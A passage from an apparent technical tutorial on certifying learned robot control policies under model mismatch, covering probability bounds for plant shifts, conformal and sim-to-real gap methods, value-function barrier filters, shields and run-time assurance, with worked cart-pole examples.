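| 100 | Vacuous | About 2.5% for the policy trained with the restriction, much higher for the other |

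At α = 1, both policies are identical to the base policy, so the gap between 0.9% and 2.5% in the first row comes from the smaller test. As α increases, the product bound rises to 100% while the observed limit barely changes. At α = 1.12, where the product bound is still somewhat useful, the robot reached the goal only about 2% sooner.

Even this limited result required short episodes. Cloete and colleagues let the policy act only a tenth as often as usual and reduced the time limit from 100 steps to 21. With 100 steps and the same base limit, the bound would have become vacuous at α = 1.05. Longer steps would probably help less against a changed plant, because more of the change accumulates within each step.

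### Total variation and KL divergence

Adding differences instead of multiplying ratios avoids the infinite α. Let t be the largest total variation between the old and new distributions of the next state, over all states and actions. It's then possible to pair the random outcomes of the two plants so that, from the same state and action, they produce the same next state with probability at least 1 − t. Two paired rollouts start in the same state and stay identical until a step where the outcomes differ. The chance of such a step in the whole episode is at most T·t, and without one, both rollouts pass or both fail. Therefore

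new violation probability ≤ e + T·t.

For Gaussian noise whose mean shifts by 0.01 standard deviations, t is 0.004. Over 250 steps this adds about 1.0, so the bound is vacuous here too.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives a much tighter bound. It measures how far distribution P is from distribution Q by the average of ln(P/Q) under P. For a Gaussian shift of δ standard deviations, it is δ²/2. The KL divergence between whole rollouts is the sum of the average divergences at each step, here 250 × 0.01²/2 = 0.0125. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation between two distributions is at most √(KL/2). The total variation between whole rollouts is therefore at most 0.08, and the new limit is 8.9%.

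The two methods start from the same shift but combine the steps differently. Summing total variation gives about 0.4·δ·T, while the KL method gives 0.5·δ·√T, so 250 steps contribute a factor of 250 to the first bound and about 16 to the second. The sum treats any difference at any step as enough to cause a failure. But over 250 steps, the shift adds up to only 2.5 standard deviations, while the random noise typically adds up to 16. Someone who saw the whole rollout could rarely tell which plant had produced it. A fall therefore can't be much more likely with one plant than with the other, because the observer could then use it to tell the plants apart.

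Pinsker's inequality is still loose for rare events. A violation is a single event with an old probability of at most e, and its new probability p has to satisfy

p·ln(p/e) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − e)) ≤ KL

whenever p is above e. With e = 1% and a KL divergence of 0.0125, p is at most 2.9%. For a constant Gaussian shift one can even calculate the exact worst case, which is 1.5%. It occurs when the rollouts that fail are those whose noise values have the largest sum.

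The table applies these bounds to three changes. The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and both orders give valid bounds, so the table shows the smaller bound.

| Change at every step | Product bound | Summed total variation | KL with Pinsker | KL used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the noise shifts by 0.01 standard deviations | None | Vacuous | 8.9% | 2.9% |
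| Chance of a knock rises from 1% to 1.1% | Vacuous | 26% | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| New fault with a chance of 0.01% | None | 3.5% | 12% | 5.0% |

Summed total variation works best for the new fault because the two plants behave identically in the 97.5% of rollouts where the fault never occurs. KL divergence suits small changes that affect every step.

All of these bounds are useful only when the change is small compared with the noise. With e = 1%, the Pinsker bound is vacuous once the mean shifts by an eighth of a standard deviation per step. A heavier pole could easily change the next angular speed by more than that if the plant has little noise. The policy might correct the difference without trouble, but the bounds don't reflect this because they compare probabilities and don't model how the loop responds to an error.

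### Conformal bounds for a stated shift

Conformal prediction, which turns the prediction errors from calibration rollouts into an interval for a new rollout, also assumes that the environment stays the same. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that remains valid for every distribution within a stated distance of the old one. The distance is measured on the score, such as the prediction error, not on every variable in the plant.

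The Lévy–Prokhorov distance, one of the distances they use, describes a shift with two numbers. Every score can change by up to ε, and a share ρ of the scores can change by any amount. The tester first chooses a higher rank among the calibration errors to allow for ρ, then adds ε to the error at that rank.

In the earlier cart-pole example, the 90th smallest of 99 calibration errors was 3°. With a predicted lean of 8°, this gave an upper bound of 11° with 90% probability. Suppose a heavier pole can increase any error by up to 1°, and 3% of rollouts can change arbitrarily. The tester now needs the 93rd smallest error. If that is 3.4°, the upper bound becomes 8 + 3.4 + 1 = 12.4°. This is above the limit of 12°, so the test no longer shows that the policy is safe with the heavier pole, although it may be.

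If 10% or more of the rollouts can change arbitrarily, no number of calibration rollouts gives a finite bound that holds with 90% probability, because all of the changed rollouts could have errors larger than any in the calibration set.

A limit on the KL divergence also works. For the Gaussian shift with a KL divergence of 0.0125 over the episode, keeping the probability at 90% requires a rank of 95 instead of 90. Using Pinsker's inequality would require a rank of 98.

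In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain why the two kinds of correction can increase the bound by very different amounts. Moving to a higher rank increases it only slightly if many calibration errors lie close together near the chosen one. Among the largest errors, where the data are sparse, moving up one rank can make the bound much larger. The other correction adds a fixed amount, whose size doesn't depend on the gaps between errors but does depend on properties of the distribution that the tester usually doesn't know.

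Rahaman and colleagues also try to make the shift smaller before correcting for it. Their robot plans a path among other moving agents, whose behaviour changes with conditions such as traffic density. A generative model learns how the agents' movements depend on the density. During operation, the robot observes the current density and generates artificial calibration data for it. The robust correction then covers the remaining difference between generated and real behaviour. In their simulations, a planner that kept its original calibration data had more safety violations. The correction still requires a bound on the generative model's error.

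### Tracking error in a contracting loop

Feedback can stop small differences from accumulating. Suppose a policy halves the cart's distance from its target at each step, and the real cart moves 1 cm further than the model predicts every time. The difference between the real and predicted positions then satisfies

dₖ₊₁ = 0.5·dₖ + 1 cm

and never exceeds 2 cm. Without feedback, it would reach 2.5 metres after 250 steps.

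A loop is contracting if any two of its trajectories converge exponentially when they follow the same reference path. If they converge at a rate λ per second and the model's error in the state's rate of change is at most D, the tracking error eventually settles at D/λ or less. The distance between trajectories often shrinks steadily only when measured with a suitable matrix M, which weights some directions more than others and can vary with the state.

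Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, combine this idea with conformal prediction:

1. Fit a model of the plant to recorded data.
2. Train a policy with PPO, using a reward that increases as the M-weighted distance from the reference path shrinks.
3. Record calibration trajectories that the model has not seen, and note the largest model error in each.
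4. Use these errors to find a limit Q that a new trajectory's largest model error stays below with probability 1 − ε.
5. With the same probability, bound the average tracking error by √m̄·Q/λ, where m̄ is the largest weight that M gives to any direction.

The published inequality divides the square root of the summed squared errors by the number of steps, κ. As κ grows, this quantity tends to zero for any error that stays bounded, so the inequality places no useful limit on the error. Dividing by √κ instead gives the root-mean-square error, and the contraction argument supports that version.

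Even with this correction, the bound can be large. In ordinary units of distance it is Q·√(m̄/m̲)/λ, where m̲ is the smallest weight. Cho and colleagues set training targets of λ = 0.5, m̄ = 10 and m̲ = 0.1, so the tracking error could be up to 20 times the model error. If the model is wrong by 5 cm per second, the bound allows a typical error of a metre. The bound also limits only an average, so it doesn't show that the robot stays out of a forbidden region.

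The bound assumes that a contracting policy exists and that the learned policy has a lower total tracking error than that policy. It also assumes that the largest model error under the contracting policy, not the learned one, follows the same distribution as in the calibration trajectories. This last assumption could fail if the contracting policy would drive at higher speeds than those in the calibration trajectories.

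In simulation, Cho and colleagues first built the model from 100,000 samples spread over all states, then from only 10,000 samples close to typical paths. For a simulated car, their policy's total tracking error rose from 1.07 to 1.47. The error of C3M, an earlier method that also uses contraction but no reinforcement learning, rose from 1.06 to 10.8. They then ran three controllers on a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, from five starting positions along one path. Their policy followed the path most reliably, ordinary PPO jittered, and C3M failed to follow it. These results compare the controllers' tracking errors and don't establish whether the bound holds.

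### Measuring the sim-to-real gap

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measure a simple model's error by comparing it with the real robot one step at a time. They put both in the same state, give both the same command and measure the distance between the resulting states. For a four-legged robot, the model is a unicycle that moves forward and turns. The model updates ten times per second and the robot's control loop runs a thousand times per second, so each comparison covers 100 steps of that loop.

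They take the largest distance found in N independent comparisons as the sim-to-real gap. The zero-failure formula for rollouts also applies here, so 688 comparisons give 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of new comparisons will stay within the gap.

Akella and colleagues then add a random error to every step of the model, drawn uniformly from all errors no larger than the gap. They test the controller in many simulated runs of this uncertain model, and if it performs well enough, they transfer it to the hardware. They did this with the four-legged robot and the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a test facility at Georgia Tech. Both had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and in the Robotarium other robots moved around unpredictably. The controllers completed their tasks in various random test scenarios without any tuning on the hardware.

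These hardware results are encouraging, but the measured gap alone doesn't guarantee them, because it holds for only 99% of single steps. If each step independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the gap, only 8% of 250-step runs stay within it throughout. To limit the chance that a run ever exceeds the gap to 1% without assuming independence, the tester would need about 173,000 comparisons instead of 688.

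Random errors are also easier to handle than constant ones. If the gap is 1 cm per step and there is no feedback, uniform random errors along one direction typically add up to 9 cm over 250 steps. A robot that falls 1 cm short on every step ends up 2.5 metres from where it should be. Both cases stay within the measured gap, but a simulation with uniform errors almost never produces the second. A worst-case certificate for all errors up to the gap would cover that case.

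The comparisons must also resemble what the robot does later. Akella and colleagues assume that they can draw states and commands independently from one fixed distribution, and note that the way to construct it will probably differ from system to system. If the comparisons include few sharp turns, we can infer little from the gap about a policy that constantly turns sharply.

### Gaps that depend on the state

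A robot may match its model well on a straight path and badly in a turn, so a single number for the gap can be too large for most situations. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, replace the single number with a function γ(x, u) of the state and the action. They compare a mathematical model with a detailed simulator, which they assume is close to reality, and do not measure the gap to hardware.

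An earlier version of the method assumed that the simulator always responds in the same way. When Sangeerth and colleagues ran a controller from that version 1,000 times from the same starting position in Gazebo, a simulator with random effects, the robot collided in 44 runs. The new version averages over the randomness:

1. Choose a grid of states that leaves no state more than a small distance from a grid point.
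2. At each grid point, run the simulator many times with every possible action, and average the next states.
3. Fit a function, such as a polynomial, that is at least as large as the difference between this average and the model's prediction at every grid point.
4. Add margins for the limited number of runs and for the states between grid points.

Calculating the margin for states between grid points requires Lipschitz constants for the model, the simulator and the fitted function. Sangeerth and colleagues note that one can estimate these constants from data, but an estimate that is too low makes the calculated gap too small.

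The averages need a lot of data. Suppose the next position varies with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the tester wants an average that is accurate to 0.2 cm with 99% probability. Chebyshev's inequality, which the method uses, requires 2,500 runs for each combination of state and action. The proof bounds the error for one combination at a time. To be 99% sure of 10,000 combinations at once, the tester would have to divide the permitted 1% chance of error among them, which raises the requirement to 25 million runs each. If the noise has a known maximum, a sharper inequality would require far fewer runs.

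The function γ also bounds the gap only for the average next state. If the simulator moves the robot 5 cm to the left or right of the model's prediction with equal probability, the average matches the prediction and the gap is zero, but the robot can still hit an obstacle 5 cm away. A safety proof therefore has to account for the random variation as well as γ.

For linear plants, the Vinnicombe distance is another way to measure the gap.

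### Assumed and measured changes

Long and colleagues state that calculating a bound for a changed distribution requires a known limit on the change. Without data from the new environment, that limit is an assumption. A result such as "at most 12%" then means "at most 12% if no next state becomes more than 1.01 times as likely". The confidence level doesn't cover this condition, because it accounts only for the randomness in drawing the old rollouts.

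Data from the new environment can replace the assumption, but measuring a small change takes many steps. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a known spread, and its mean shifts by the same amount in every state. Even if the measured shift is zero, it takes about 66,000 steps in the new environment, or 265 cart-pole episodes, to show with 99% confidence that the true shift is at most 0.01 standard deviations. If all those episodes finish without a violation, counting them is enough to limit the violation probability to 1.7% with the same confidence. The direct KL bound gives 2.9%, and it also depends on the confidence in the old limit.

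A new count is usually better when the tester can run complete episodes in the new environment. Carrying a bound over makes more sense when a full run could damage the robot but short comparisons are safe. It can also save work when one measurement of the gap serves many policies, as long as the comparisons cover the states and actions that each policy uses.

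## Checking learned value functions and safety filters

A safety filter, also called a shield, replaces a policy's dangerous actions. If the filter works with every policy, a developer can retrain or replace the policy without repeating the whole safety check. But the filter relies on a model or a learned function, which may not match the real plant. Checking the filter's robustness therefore means finding how much the plant can change before the filter allows an action that makes a safety violation unavoidable.

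### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a control barrier function h, which assigns a number to every state. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, define it by two conditions:

- h(x) is negative in every unsafe state.
- Whenever h(x) ≥ 0, some action leads to a next state where h is at least (1 − α)·h(x). The constant α is above 0 and at most 1.

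The first condition separates safe from unsafe states. The second means that some action always keeps h from falling too fast, so the state never has to leave the region where h ≥ 0. A filter can therefore guarantee safety indefinitely by checking one step at a time. A control barrier function works with any policy because it only requires that a suitable action exists, whereas a barrier function fitted to rollouts describes the loop with one policy.

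For the one-dimensional cart, positions left of −0.5 are forbidden, so h(x) = x + 0.5 is a natural choice. A filter that assumes the nominal motor, b = 1, allows a move u only if u ≥ −α(x + 0.5). With the real motor, the largest permitted move to the left changes h to (1 − αb)·h(x), which stays nonnegative as long as b ≤ 1/α.

With α = 1, this filter has no tolerance for a stronger motor. At x = 1 it allows the move −1, and a motor with b = 1.6 takes the cart to −0.6, inside the forbidden zone. With α = 0.5, the filter reduces the move to −0.75, and the same motor takes the cart only to −0.2. For any positive b up to 2, this stricter filter keeps the cart safe under every policy and from every safe starting state. However, it slows control, because it overrides the usual policy uₖ = −xₖ whenever the cart is more than 0.5 metres to the right of its target.

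### Barrier functions from reinforcement learning

A barrier function is hard to design by hand for a complicated plant, but reinforcement learning can supply one. The value of a state is the total future reward under the best policy, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough penalty for failure gives every state in the safe set a higher value than every state outside it, so a threshold on the value function separates the two. The safe set contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. From any other state, failure is inevitable, even if it has not happened yet. Raising the penalty further doesn't change the values of safe states, because the best policy never incurs it from those states.

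The required penalty depends on how long failure can take. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. If every doomed state fails within 10 steps, any penalty above 12.7 is enough. If failure can take 500 steps, the formula gives about 15,300, because discounting makes a distant penalty count for less.

The proof assumes a deterministic plant, an exact value function and a limit on the time to failure. The result doesn't extend to policies that are allowed a small risk of failure. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the right penalty makes every level of risk equally rewarding, so training could return a policy that always fails.

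Tan and colleagues use a simpler reward of 1 for every step that ends outside the unsafe states and 0 for a failure, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, every safe state has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. A state that must fail within H steps has a value of at most (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), or 9.6 for H = 10. For a value function V and a threshold R between these two values, h = V − R is a control barrier function.

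A learned V can also provide a barrier function if its error is small enough everywhere. The theorem allows errors of up to half the gap between safe and doomed values, which is 45.2 in this example (the paper gives about 47, which doesn't fit its formula). This tolerance applies only when α is close to 1. With the experiments' values of R = 50 and α = 0.1, the theorem covers errors only up to 2.6.

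### Errors larger than the margin

The gap between safe and doomed values shrinks as failure takes longer. If a heavy vehicle can slide for up to 200 steps before it hits an obstacle, doomed states can have values of up to 86.6, while safe states still have a value of 100. A threshold halfway between these values, at 93.3, leaves a margin of 6.7 on each side.

If the network overestimates the value of a doomed state by 8, it outputs 94.6, and the filter lets the vehicle enter a state from which a collision is unavoidable. If it underestimates the value of a safe state by 8, it outputs 92, and the filter blocks a harmless action. A threshold of 50 would fail here even with exact values, because it works only if every doomed state fails within 68 steps (1.4 seconds on the cart-pole).

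On a plant with continuous states, an ordinary neural network can't meet the theorem's error limit everywhere. For H = 10, the true value jumps from at most 9.6 to 100 at the edge of the safe set. The network's output changes continuously, so close to the edge it must be wrong by at least half the jump, which is the limit. The learned function may still be a valid barrier function, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Confirming that it is valid requires checking the two barrier conditions directly.

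A change in the plant can also cause a large error. If a heavier pole turns a safe state into one that fails within 10 steps, the state's true value drops from 100 to below 10. A network that was accurate for the old pole is then wrong by more than 90.

### Validity and coverage

Tan and colleagues check a learned barrier function by sampling states. Its validity is the share of states in which both conditions hold. Its coverage is the share of states with h ≥ 0, where the filter allows the plant to operate. Both measures matter, because a function that is negative everywhere has a validity of 100% but a coverage of zero.

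They trained several value networks on a simulated cart-pole, with five runs of each. One version limited the network's output to between 0 and 100. Another received extra training on unsafe states, whose correct value is known to be 0. They tested each filter by letting it correct a policy that chose actions at random.

| Network | Reward of its own policy (maximum 500) | Validity | Coverage | Average steps before failure, random policy with filter |
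|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 493 | 48% | 77% | 9 |
| Limited output | 500 | 75% | 48% | 21 |
| Extra training on unsafe states | 465 | 60% | 60% | 21 |

The plain network balanced the pole almost perfectly when it chose the actions itself, but it was nearly useless as a filter. Its policy rarely came near the unsafe states, so its reward was weak evidence of how accurate its values were there. A network with both changes reached a validity of about 100% and was the best filter, but some episodes still ended in a violation.

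Such failures can occur even when sampled validity is 100%. If 688 fresh states all satisfy both conditions, this gives 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of states violate them. That 1% may lie along the edge of the safe set, where the filter has to act. The sampled states may also differ from those the filtered policy visits.

The choice of training data has a similar effect. In later experiments on three simulated walking and hopping robots, Tan and colleagues trained filters from recorded data and again tested them with random actions. Recordings of random behaviour gave a better filter than recordings from an expert policy, and the best filter overall, on two of the three robots, because a filter needs training examples of the mistakes it has to correct.

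### Filters that allow for uncertainty

A developer can prepare a filter for disturbances by training its value function against an adversary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) defines a trajectory's safety value as its lowest safety margin at any step. The policy is trained to raise this value and the adversary to lower it. A state belongs to the robust safe set if some action keeps the value at zero or above, whatever the adversary does.

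Li and colleagues prove that their method finds the right values for deterministic plants with finitely many states and actions. The guarantee assumes that the adversary can apply every disturbance the real plant will meet. For larger plants, the policy and the adversary are neural networks, and a poorly trained adversary makes states look safer than they are.

In the earlier example, the plant's deviation grows by 20% per step, xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ, with actions between −1 and 1. If disturbances can also push the state by up to 0.2 per step, and the plant fails when the deviation exceeds 6 in either direction, the robust safe set extends to 4 on each side. If the adversary has only learned to push by 0.1, the set seems to extend to 4.5. But from 4.3, a constant outward push of 0.2 moves the state to 4.36 in one step and eventually past 6, even with full control effort.

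Other plants respond at random, with unknown probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample each action in each state and calculate an interval for the probability of each outcome. Their shield starts with a permitted violation probability and tracks how much of it remains. It allows an action only if the expected risk stays within the remaining amount under the worst probabilities in the intervals.

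Suppose the risk budget is 5%, and an action led to a risky state in 90 of 1,000 samples. From that state, even the best policy fails half the time. The estimated risk is 4.5%, so a shield that uses this estimate allows the action. The upper end of a 95% interval for the probability of reaching the risky state is about 11%, which gives a risk of 5.5%, so the robust shield blocks the action. With 900 cases in 10,000 samples, the upper end falls to 9.6%, which gives a risk of 4.8%, so the robust shield allows it too.

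This guarantee assumes that the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues choose the intervals so that this holds with 95% confidence. They also need a finite list of states for the safety check, and either the list of possible transitions or a minimum probability for each. If the plant changes after sampling, its new probabilities may lie outside the intervals.

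In six simulated tasks, the robust shields met the required safety level, while shields based on point estimates often missed it when there were few samples. In one task, small samples gave intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement. The proof is stronger evidence of safety than these tests, because each evaluation had only 15 episodes. Even 15 episodes without a failure would show only that the violation probability is below 18%, at 95% confidence.

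For continuous plants, a filter can check whether a trusted backup controller could still keep the plant safe after the proposed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes such a filter, called a shield. It learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that also estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. The shield predicts a region of likely states for each step under the backup controller. It passes the action only if these regions avoid all unsafe states and the last one lies inside a set that the plant's state never leaves under the backup controller.

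The main assumption is that this backup and its set already exist and work on the real plant. The models' uncertainty must also be accurate, and the predicted states must be close to normally distributed. The published formula makes the regions too small because it uses the normal distribution of a single variable. With the cart-pole's four state variables and a tolerance of 0.01%, each region leaves out about 0.8% of the probability, even if the model is perfect.

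Goodall and Belardinelli observed no violations with the shield in any of ten simulated tasks at the end of training, though some had occurred earlier, before the models were accurate. The learned policy was still unsafe without the shield. In a task with a hopping robot, the robot stayed upright and received the full reward for doing so, but the learned policy never controlled it because the shield intervened at every step.

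A filter can also invalidate its own error bound. Some filters add a margin r for model error to the second barrier condition and use conformal prediction to choose r from recorded trajectories. Increasing the margin changes the filter's actions, which take the plant to different states, where the model error may be larger than in the recorded trajectories.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. The safe region is x ≥ 0. The model predicts that a positive action increases x, but in the real plant it reduces x. All calibration runs use a constant action of −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. The 90th percentile of the model error gives a margin of 1.34. To satisfy this margin, the filter chooses large positive actions, which make every run unsafe.

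To solve this, they change the filter gradually and record new trajectories after each change. The next margin must cover the measured error plus the most error that the change in actions could add. Suppose the current margin is 1.0, the measured error bound is 0.7, and changing the margin by 1 can change the error by at most 0.2. The margin can then be reduced by 0.25 to 0.75, because the new error would be at most 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75.

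The guarantee requires a valid upper bound on how much the new actions can increase the model error. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate this bound from Lipschitz constants of the plant, the model and the filter, and it grows exponentially with the length of the run. New trajectories must also start from the same distribution as the calibration trajectories. The updates account only for changes in the filter, so a change in the plant requires a new calibration.

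### A run-time assurance test with the wrong mass

Engineers also use the term run-time assurance for a filter with a trusted backup controller. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) uses one with policies that choose both an action and how long to hold it. Before each action, the filter uses linear equations to predict the plant's next position or angle. If the prediction crosses a threshold, an LQR controller takes over for the shortest available interval.

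The certificate is a Lyapunov function that never increases while the backup acts. It holds for the linearised plant, as long as the backup doesn't need more force than the actuator can deliver. It doesn't prove that the filter correctly predicts the result of the policy's own actions.

On the nominal plants, the filter rarely intervened, with a rate of 0.04% for one cart-pole policy and zero for the SAC policies. Haroon and colleagues then changed the plant's mass to 0.7 and 1.3 times nominal. They report that performance declined gradually and that the filter handled cases that the policy could not.

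For a pendulum made of a uniform rod, changing the mass acts like changing the motor's gain. Gravity accelerates a light rod and a heavy one equally, but the same torque produces 43% more acceleration at 0.7 times the original mass and 23% less at 1.3 times. Near upright, an LQR backup controller with fast sampling should tolerate both changes.

The prediction is more sensitive to the rod's mass. A torque of 1 newton metre, held for 0.4 seconds, adds 13.8° to the predicted rotation of a 1-metre rod that weighs 1 kg, and 19.6° if the rod weighs 0.7 kg. If the filter still uses the nominal mass of 1 kg for the lighter rod, its prediction is wrong by almost 6°. On the pendulum in the study, the filter's threshold is only 1.9° from the angle at which the backup reaches its torque limit, so the filter could pass an action that takes the pendulum beyond the backup's range. The error grows with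 the square of the holding time, so shorter intervals reduce it quickly.

### The order of the checks

A tester should check the filter alone before testing it with the policy:

1. **Barrier conditions on fresh samples.** Draw states that played no part in training, and include many just inside the edge where h = 0. For each state with h ≥ 0, look for an action that satisfies the second condition. Use the plant or a trusted simulator to find the next state, because the learned network may repeat its own error. Record the coverage as well.
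2. **The filter under model mismatch.** Keep the filter fixed and vary the plant across the uncertainty set. Pair the filter with a policy that proposes the most dangerous actions, starting near the edge of the safe set. In the cart example with α = 1 and b = 1.6, small random moves could miss the failure, but the move −1 from x = 1 reveals it immediately.
3. **The filter and the policy together.** Run complete episodes with the final policy in each environment. Count violations to bound their probability, and record the intervention rate. Also check whether the loop still settles, because a filter can make a stable policy oscillate near a boundary. Include the filter's computing time in the test, since it adds delay to the loop.

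The policy and filter must be tested together because the policy determines which states the filter has to handle. But the combined test may trigger the filter only rarely. At an intervention rate of 0.04%, 688 cart-pole episodes of 250 steps contain only about 69 interventions. A test with no violations bounds the violation probability for that policy and filter together, but a more aggressive policy could trigger the filter hundreds of times as often.
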